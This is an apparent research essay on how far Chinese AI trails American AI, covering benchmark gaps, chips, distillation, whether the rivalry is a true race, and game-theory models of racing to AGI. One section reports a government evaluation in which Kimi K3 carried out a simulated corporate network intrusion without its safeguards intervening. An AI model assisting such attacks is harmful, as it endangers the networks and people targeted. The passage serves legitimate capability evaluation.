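| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months | The Decoder |
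| Tveit Ihle | Before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Hindustan Times |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3% | Mint |
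| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

### Why the figures disagree

Percentage gaps in test scores are the least informative measure of how far behind Chinese AI is. In October a Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, and in November another was 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of the difference came from newer American models. Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and Chinese models do slightly worse on the new ones, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

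But the choice of test can produce a difference this large even when the models stay the same. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 81 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8's 85 on tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 to 26 on long programming projects. When both models can do most of a test, neither can get far ahead, so an average over easy tests doesn't show how far apart they are on hard ones. The same caution applies to the 2.7% gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity.

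Chinese models also look worse on tests whose questions are kept secret. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, which would help them most where the questions are public. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It nearly matched the leading models only in mathematics.

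People who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months China is behind. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in August, after American models scored 148 in January and 154 in April. The Chinese model's score falls between the two American scores, so the lag is somewhere between four months, counting from April, and seven, counting from January. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

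Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier in 2026. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading American models had recently improved faster than usual. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes a similar point about the model that Moonshot released in July. He guessed that it was six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but thought that each month now contained more progress.

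The organizations measuring the gap have their own interests. CAISI, an American government body, reports one of the larger gaps, and The Decoder suspects it of having a political agenda. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports one of the smaller gaps, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy.

Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI saw it widening in May, while Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from between six and ten months at the start of 2025, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before* reported as a finding about Chinese AI in general. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have taken the lead in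 under a year. But by November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that American laboratories had pulled further ahead. A lag of about half a year, which shrinks after a good Chinese release and grows after a good American one, fits most of this evidence better than a steady trend in either direction.

### What six months mean in practice

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking. In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The 41 flaws came from the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

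In the other test, the models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to between 28 and 29. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. People who download Kimi K3 get a model that will attack a small, badly defended network if they ask, so it can do harm even though it is behind. The simulated network had no defenders, though, while a real company's security staff would try to stop the attack.

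Chinese models are also good enough to compete for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work. By contrast, they argue, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Chips and memory

Chinese AI lags mainly because Chinese companies are short of computing power. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion calculations a second at low precision, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. By these figures, a Chinese company would need roughly 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and would have to make them work together without losing too much time.

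Memory is a separate bottleneck. A chip has to fetch a model's numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and a large model has trillions. The Huawei chip has half as much memory as Nvidia's (144 gigabytes against 288) and reads from it about a fifth as fast. Software is another obstacle, because developers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek is moving its code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

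Chinese companies got around the export controls by renting computers in other Asian countries. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has since delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

The controls have also changed how Chinese engineers design models. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only a few parts of the model for each word and so needs fewer calculations. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers see its use as a direct response to the chip shortage. These models still need computing power, and American laboratories can use the same design on better chips.

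Washington has lifted its ban on selling China Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip that is at least a generation behind the newest. Beijing has so far turned it down, so part of China's chip shortage is now its own choice.

### Copying from the leaders

Distillation makes the lag shorter than chips alone would allow, because a laboratory that copies a leader's model can skip some of the leader's experiments. Anthropic accused Moonshot of an organised effort to distil its models, and by late July Moonshot had not replied publicly. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

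Outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes. thezvi thinks it was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, but far from all of it. He thinks many of the model's gains come from its very large size, 2.8 trillion parameters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives more credit to skill and experience in Z.ai's case. The company has been working on the same line of language models since March 2021, longer than almost anyone else.

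The next year may provide a rough test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and American companies increasingly hide their models' written-out reasoning, the part most useful to a copier. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. A sharp slowdown in Chinese progress would suggest that distillation mattered a lot, but the loss of rented chips at the same time will make it hard to separate the two causes.

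Congress is also considering a bill, advanced by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, to stop foreign companies from using American frontier models in this way. White objects in *Eight Days in China* that American businesses are adopting the resulting Chinese open models, so a ban would hurt them at least as much as it would hurt Chinese laboratories. That may be true of their costs, but the objection doesn't address the aim of keeping China further behind.

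### Qian's six claims

In December 2026 Zilan Qian examined six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the other three concern outcomes (commercial success, the use of Chinese open-weight models, and diffusion). She thinks most of them matter little to frontier capability and that people often get the facts about them wrong.

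**Talent.** People who think China has an advantage point to researchers who returned from the US, such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's Yao Shunyu. Qian replies with a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips to test ideas on.

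This is convincing about emigrants, but the study doesn't include people who never left China. Qian also notes, as a sign of weakness, that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. It could equally show that a small team trained mostly in China can stay within a year of the frontier, in which case China doesn't need many emigrants to return.

A little evidence, from one former employee's estimate, suggests that Chinese laboratories are slower even when they have plenty of staff. Index.vn quotes a former ByteDance engineer named Zhang, who estimated that Google could complete a full round of training in three months and ByteDance in about half a year. He blamed chips, infrastructure and poor data.

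China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, which could be an advantage because AI data centres use a lot of power. Qian answers that China has less electricity per person than the US, that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that power is useless for AI without chips.

Her point about chips is much better than the other two. The number of people sharing the grid makes no difference to a data centre, and a government that wanted more power for AI could take some from its factories. But power can't produce computation without chips and memory. Cheap electricity helps China a bit now by making less efficient chips affordable to run, and it would help much more if Huawei could produce enough of them.

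The Chinese state collects a lot of data on its citizens and treats data as a national asset. Qian thinks this confuses raw data with useful data. In pre-training, the first stage of training a model, developers use huge amounts of text. Chinese and American laboratories get this text from largely the same, mostly Western internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and companies such as Tencent keep outsiders from accessing what people write on their platforms.

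In post-training, the next stage, developers improve the model with specialised examples and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training is projected to grow from about 5% of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. Post-training can teach a model skills such as fixing a program, which large amounts of street-camera footage don't teach. Chinese companies that make post-training data are at a very early stage, so Chinese laboratories still buy it.

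Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* argues instead that Chinese laboratories have the advantage in data, because they can use the global internet as well as Chinese internet data, which American laboratories have little use for. It also argues that China has better data from particular industries. The industrial data could well make Chinese models better at running a Chinese factory. It is less likely to help with the general reasoning and programming on which the lag is measured, unless it includes records of how experts solve problems.

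**Use, sales and diffusion.** China has strengths here, though not at the frontier. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its release, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. But popularity has not brought in much money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models, closed providers took 96% of revenue from May to September 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese AI industry to lose money until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price.

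The strongest objection to Qian is that she judges these advantages over too short a period. She asks whether they would change the frontier during an American slowdown, and if the slowdown lasts a year, she is probably right. But the chip shortage may not last five or ten years. A Harvard Kennedy School commentary argues that export controls gave Chinese companies a "sense of urgency" about building their own chips and software. Asia Society's impression from Shanghai's 2026 AI conference was similar: the limits are real, but Chinese companies are adapting to them. If they succeed, the electricity and engineers that Qian dismisses will start to matter.

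The Harvard commentary also disputes that frontier models are the right thing to measure, because putting AI into factories takes local officials, willing manufacturers and a large home market, which a country doesn't get just by having the best model. This is an answer to people who think the frontier decides everything, but not to Qian, who is only trying to establish who leads at the frontier.

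### Lack of chips, money or belief?

In early 2025, American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips, but no Chinese company was. Chinese companies might lack the chips, the money, or the belief that AGI is close enough to justify the expense, and ChinaTalk found advocates for each explanation. The lack of such clusters therefore doesn't show that China isn't trying to build AGI, though people often infer this.

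If more chips became available, Chinese AI companies would respond differently depending on why they are behind. Companies that were short of chips would buy them immediately and put many of them in one place. Companies that were short of money would change little until they had raised more. Companies that didn't believe in AGI would buy only what they needed to serve customers, even if they could afford more.

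Chinese companies' use of rented computers suggests a shortage of chips. They rented abroad when they could, and Z.ai reportedly fell behind schedule when Washington made this harder. A company content with small clusters would have been less affected. But the rentals don't prove that anyone believes in AGI, since Z.ai also needs chips to answer its customers' questions.

Chinese AI laboratories were clearly short of money in early 2025. Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, and Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and about $12 billion into Chinese AI, though the Chinese state also spends a lot. Money has since become less scarce for the leading Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek and Z.ai raised billions of dollars in 2026, and Z.ai's delays came after its fundraising.

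The argument that China lacks belief in AGI rests on how it used the chips it already had. By some estimates, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across small clusters that were often half idle. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that no investor believed in AGI enough to combine them into large clusters.

Counting chips this way is misleading, partly because they belonged to many owners and no investor could simply have collected them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes China's dozens of capable laboratories as a strength, but they also divide a scarce supply of chips. The chips were also weak. Even 100,000 of Huawei's new ones would do only as much arithmetic as about 4,000 to 6,000 of Nvidia's.

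Belief in AGI also affects how much money labs can raise, because investors won't fund what they think is a fantasy. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu once called AGI's advocates "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

### What Alibaba's 380 billion yuan shows

In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years. This was more than its total capital spending in the previous decade, and the largest investment in AI infrastructure that a private Chinese company had announced. Alibaba had the money and was willing to commit it more than two years after the export controls began, when it could not be sure of getting the best chips.

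Alibaba's plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, so over three years it would spend about as much as Google spent in 2024 alone ($52.6 billion). Amazon spent $77.8 billion that year and Microsoft $75.6 billion. Disbelief in AGI could explain some of the difference, but companies also have little reason to pay for data centres they can't fill with good chips.

The plan also makes sense if AGI never arrives, because Alibaba earns money by renting out computers. Putting most of the 380 billion yuan into one enormous training cluster would have been a bet on AGI, whereas building data centres around the country for banks and online shops would be an ordinary cloud business. The announcement covered both kinds of spending, so we can't tell from it which Alibaba had in mind.

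Beijing's refusal of the H200 is better evidence, but only about the government. Like the rationing of Nvidia chips that Chan pointed to, it suggests that Beijing is in no hurry to build AGI. Beijing could still want AGI later and refuse the chips now, because a Chinese chip industry would remain if Washington withdrew its permission to sell them. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing would rather have cheap models it can export than the most powerful model, which would also explain the refusal. It is hard to tell whether Beijing really prefers cheap models or is making the best of a chip shortage.

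So the companies behave as if they want more computing power than they can get, and the government behaves as if it can wait.

### From capability to intent

Chinese models have stayed within about a year of the frontier since 2023, even though the frontier has advanced a great deal in that time. Keeping up takes skill and sustained effort, and the Chinese state could have stopped it if it had wanted to. This is evidence against the idea that China is indifferent to powerful AI, or that the Party is already suppressing it.

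China's lag in AI is weak evidence of whether it is trying to build AGI. Fast progress doesn't show that a laboratory is aiming for AGI, because one that only wants to sell a good programming assistant has to improve its models about as fast as one that wants to replace every programmer. The lag doesn't show that Beijing lacks ambition either, because a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would also be behind.

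The evidence would be clearer if Beijing started letting Chinese companies buy as many H200s as Nvidia would sell. If DeepSeek and Alibaba then built the largest clusters they could afford and used them mainly for training, it would be hard to maintain that only Americans believe in AGI. If they used the chips mostly to run existing chatbots for more customers, the Skeptic would have a much better case than in 2025, when nobody could tell what the companies would have done with more chips.

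## Whether the competition is a race

If DeepSeek did build the largest cluster it could afford, it would be trying to reach AGI, but it would not necessarily be racing anyone. A race in the strict sense needs four things:

1. There are at least two parties.
2. They are heading for the same finish line.
3. Each is trying to get there before the others.
4. Whoever arrives first wins a prize that later arrivals don't get.

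*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar test. It defines a country as racing to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to get there faster than others. The paper adds that a race needs a clear end. Countries compete over economic output, but "there is no GDP race" because no level of output settles the contest. For AGI, the paper takes that end to be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

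Moving fast isn't enough. A Chinese founder who works weekends because his investors are impatient is not racing the Americans.

### AGI, diffusion, chips and weapons

People call at least four competitions "the AI race", and they meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Competition | Same finish line? | Each trying to be first? | Prize for being first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Roughly | American companies are; Beijing apparently isn't | Disputed |
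| Diffusion | No | Each wants more users | Only where customers can't easily switch |
| Chips | No | China wants independence, the US wants to keep its lead | No |
| Military AI | No | Each wants to be stronger | Only if AI can make one side unbeatable |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. DeepSeek is also trying to build AGI, but its researchers rarely work overtime, and its founder expects to keep publishing his best models, which would be odd if he wanted the rewards of being first. The Chinese government has no known AGI project and has turned down chips that would speed one up. On present evidence, some Chinese companies are following a race among American companies, but the two governments are not racing each other.

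**Diffusion.** AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version of the contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that the US would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". That victory would not happen on a particular day, and a Brazilian hospital can use software from both countries. Being early helps where switching is expensive for customers, so there may be small races for particular markets. China's adoption targets are deadlines for its own economy, and it could meet them all even if the US did better.

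Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, describes two separate chip ecosystems. American companies design chips and have them made mostly in Taiwan, while Chinese companies now design and make theirs at home. He thinks the main comparison is the total computing power each can produce. The two countries don't share a finish line, because China is trying to stop depending on foreigners and the US is trying to stay ahead. But their competition over chips still has the escalation that people fear in a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

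**Military AI** is an arms race in the ordinary sense, in which each side builds because the other does, with no end point. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, while defence officials and contractors warned about China. The competition would become a race in the strict sense only if AI could give one side a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite sceptics who think military strength will still depend on manufacturing large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

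Using one name for all four makes it easy to support a claim about one with evidence about another. Chinese drone swarms and Huawei's new chips are good evidence of competition, but not of a race to AGI.

### How the idea took hold in Washington

OpenAI was using the idea of a race with China before it had a product. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

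Before ChatGPT, most Americans who warned about competition from China meant competition in technology generally. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on uses of AI such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared, people around the Biden administration adopted the more specific beliefs that AGI was coming soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would stay ahead for good. These beliefs describe a race rather than a general rivalry because they include a specific goal and a lasting advantage for reaching it first.

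Two essays from 2024 spread these ideas further. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which said that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because if the US had a comfortable lead, it could use some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

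Amodei's "entente" essay followed in October. It called for rapid scaling, chip controls and shared benefits, and for democracies to achieve military superiority with AI so that their rivals would eventually give up competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

The following month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Critics complained that its report gave little evidence of a Chinese programme to race against. In January 2025, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* found that the recommendation had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy, and that most politicians still wanted a general technological lead.

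The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and opened with the claim that the country was in a race for "global dominance". The administration planned to win mainly by getting as many people as possible to use American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that it had also just decided to let Nvidia sell some chips to China again, which annoyed Washington's security experts. Selling chips to a rival makes sense in a race for market share but very little sense in a race to build AGI first.

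Washington later allowed sales of the better H200 as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently been racing either. It is therefore doubtful that either government is in a race to AGI by the strict definition.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh began worrying about talk of an AI race earlier than most. *An AI race for strategic advantage*, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They thought then that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead in AI.

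His later, harsher essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argues that neither Chinese rhetoric nor investment shows a race to superintelligence, and that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and some want contracts, investment or looser rules. The story may come true if enough people act on it.

There is plenty of evidence that people profit from calling the competition a race. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training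 data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that any month of extra speed helps national security more than oversight would by reducing risk.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the narrative less to companies than to officials and policy experts who see AI as essential to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

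The claim that the US and China are in an AI race can be true even if people profit from making it. People also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten chip export controls, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to loosen them. Some advocates are probably using the race to justify policies they already wanted, but they may also sincerely disagree about how to win it.

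The word "fiction" is less accurate now in one respect. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025, they could say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. Since then, Z.ai has announced its self-training programme, and DeepSeek's founder has told investors that nearly everything the company has will go into finding the limits of machine intelligence. Xi had already told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. This evidence of ambition comes from China and was not invented by Americans or their lobbyists. The public record is still consistent with the narrower claim that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence.

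### Three replies

**A government in such a race would hide it**, but hiding leaves traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight, neither of which they would expect in a real race. The secrecy objection is stronger for the armed forces, because outsiders can see so little of what they do. But if a lack of evidence is treated as a sign of good concealment, no evidence can count against the existence of a race.

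Another is that **it is safer to assume the worst**. Even if there is only a one-in-five chance that Beijing is secretly racing, losing could be so bad that the US should prepare for it. This is a good argument for protecting models from theft and gathering better intelligence on Chinese laboratories, both of which would be worthwhile anyway. It is a much weaker argument for going faster, because building AGI in a hurry makes accidents more likely and gives China a reason to hurry too.

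The best reply is that if the first country to get AGI can dominate the rest, Chinese leaders will eventually notice, even if they don't say they want AGI now, and it would be foolish to wait until they do. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can make its advantage permanent.

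Whether there is a prize depends on how the technology turns out. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three camps on this question, and only the "dominance" camp describes a race with a prize. It thinks that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. The "extinction" camp also expects very fast progress but thinks whoever builds the AI will lose control of it, so being first wins nothing. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without letting one country overpower the others.

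The country that leads in AI might not be able to overwhelm its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A rival only months behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, and today's AI companies could not reliably prevent the theft. If an intelligence explosion did put the leader far ahead, the speed of that progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

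The blog essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what they expect an American government to do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, bomb Chinese data centres, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. The Manhattan Project, supporters' usual model, is an awkward one because its leaders continued after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and their success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too.

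### The suicide race as a game

Tegmark thinks there is no real prize for winning. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the competition a "suicide race", unlike an arms race, whose winner at least ends up better off than the loser. He doesn't put numbers on this, but made-up numbers can show what his conclusion depends on.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build AGI. If both refrain, each gets 0. If one builds alone and keeps control, it gets +10 and the other gets −10. If both build and both keep control, neither gains on the other, so each gets 0. If either country loses control, both get −100. The probability of losing control is *p* if one country builds and *q* if both do.

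A country whose rival refrains can expect this from building:

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

That is better than 0 only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, a purely selfish country would rather nobody built AGI than build it alone.

If the rival is building, a country that stays out has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*. If it also builds, its expected payoff is −100*q*. Building is therefore better unless *q* is above 0.1 + 0.9*p*, which is 0.28 when *p* is 0.2.

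Here are the expected payoffs to one country when *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.25:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It refrains** | 0 | −28 |
| **It builds** | −12 | −25 |

Neither country wants to build alone, and each would build if it were sure that the other would. They could both refrain indefinitely, or both build, which is much worse for both. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs assurance about the other. With these numbers, a country does better by building only if it is more than 80% sure its rival will build. Two countries with the same aims and the same fear of accidents could therefore behave in opposite ways because they believed different things about their rivals.

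Tegmark borrows the line "the only winning move is not to play" from the film *WarGames*. One of his readers replied that the winning move is instead agreement. The table supports the reader, because a country that refrains while its rival builds gets −28, the worst of the four results.

**If the danger is small, beliefs about the rival don't matter.** When *p* is 0.05 and *q* is below 0.145, building is best whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries build although both would prefer that neither did. Another of Tegmark's readers put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at between 5% and 25%, which includes the 9% threshold. Somebody who put the chance at 5% would build even if the rival refrained, but somebody who put it at 25% would not.

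**Whether a country should build when its rival does depends partly on whether the two projects would fail for the same reason.** If each has an independent 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 36%, and the country should stay out even if its rival builds. If both rely on the same safety methods, which either work or don't, the combined chance stays close to 20%, and the country should build if its rival does. When the risks are completely independent, joining a rival is never worthwhile once *p* is above 10%. The reckless haste of a race would raise *q* further.

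**How bad is losing?** The −10 is based on the assumption that living under a rival's dominance is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Some people think permanent totalitarian rule would be about as bad as extinction, a view similar to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from an essay on superintelligence. If we change −10 to −100, a country should answer a rival's project with its own unless catastrophe is certain. But building alone is still worthwhile only when *p* is below 1/11. So even someone who fears a Chinese victory above all else needs to know whether China is trying to win.

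Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work through a similar game with different numbers. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume, where a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still never the worse choice, since a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by refraining. Their conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

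### Can talk of a race start one?

In the game, announcing a race could start one. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the Americans will build AGI no matter what. With the numbers in the table, they should not build it themselves. Then they read an American plan that announces a race for global dominance, and they raise their estimate to 90%. Now they should build AGI, although neither the technology nor their own aims have changed. When the Americans discover the Chinese project, they will take it as evidence that China was racing all along.

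Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways this might happen. The rival may decide it has to race to avoid being dominated, or may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint has become impossible. Rendall and colleagues make the same warning central to their advice. They don't think China is racing to superintelligence, but they say it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely believed. The US would then risk being overtaken, fighting a war or losing control of AI, which they consider the worst of the three.

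There is little direct evidence for the effect. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is easy to believe, because an official who asks for caution is in a weak position when his colleagues can quote the other side promising to win.

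In 2022, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China, partly because it feared a race to AGI. The controls gave China more reason to build its own chip industry, and Americans now cite that industry as proof of how determined China is. But Beijing already wanted its own chips, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

Talk of an AGI race has had time to become self-fulfilling, but so far it hasn't. By late 2026, China still had no known national AGI project, although its officials had heard a US congressional commission call for an AGI Manhattan Project and a US president promise dominance. Tegmark's claim that the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will race looks too strong. Chinese leaders may discount American slogans, much as Americans discount theirs. They may also believe the slogans but lack the chips to respond, in which case the effect could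 appear later.

Talk of a race can't explain all of China's ambition either. In May 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, Liang Wenfeng announced that he would build AGI. If American officials stopped using the word "race", Chinese officials could still see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and hear their founders promise superintelligence. A change in language would reassure them only if American behaviour changed too.

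### The missile gap

Americans have believed in a one-sided race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US Air Force intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, but he couldn't say why without revealing secret spy flights.

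By September 1961 satellite photographs had cut the American estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the missile gap was in America's favour. The Soviets had found their first long-range missile too clumsy and were waiting for a better one.

The correction didn't end the build-up. The US went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force until it passed the American total around 1970. The Soviets were reacting partly to the American build-up and partly to their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so historians can't easily say how much the imaginary gap contributed to the Soviet expansion.

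The strongest resemblance to AI is in who spread the alarm. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobbyists to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force of the 1950s fits that description well.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting, whereas Beijing has never claimed to be close to AGI. Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, but today they know they are ahead and fear losing their lead. The comparison is also less comforting than people who cite it tend to assume, because the Soviet Union was a real rival with a real missile programme, and within about a decade it had the large force that Americans had wrongly feared in 1960.

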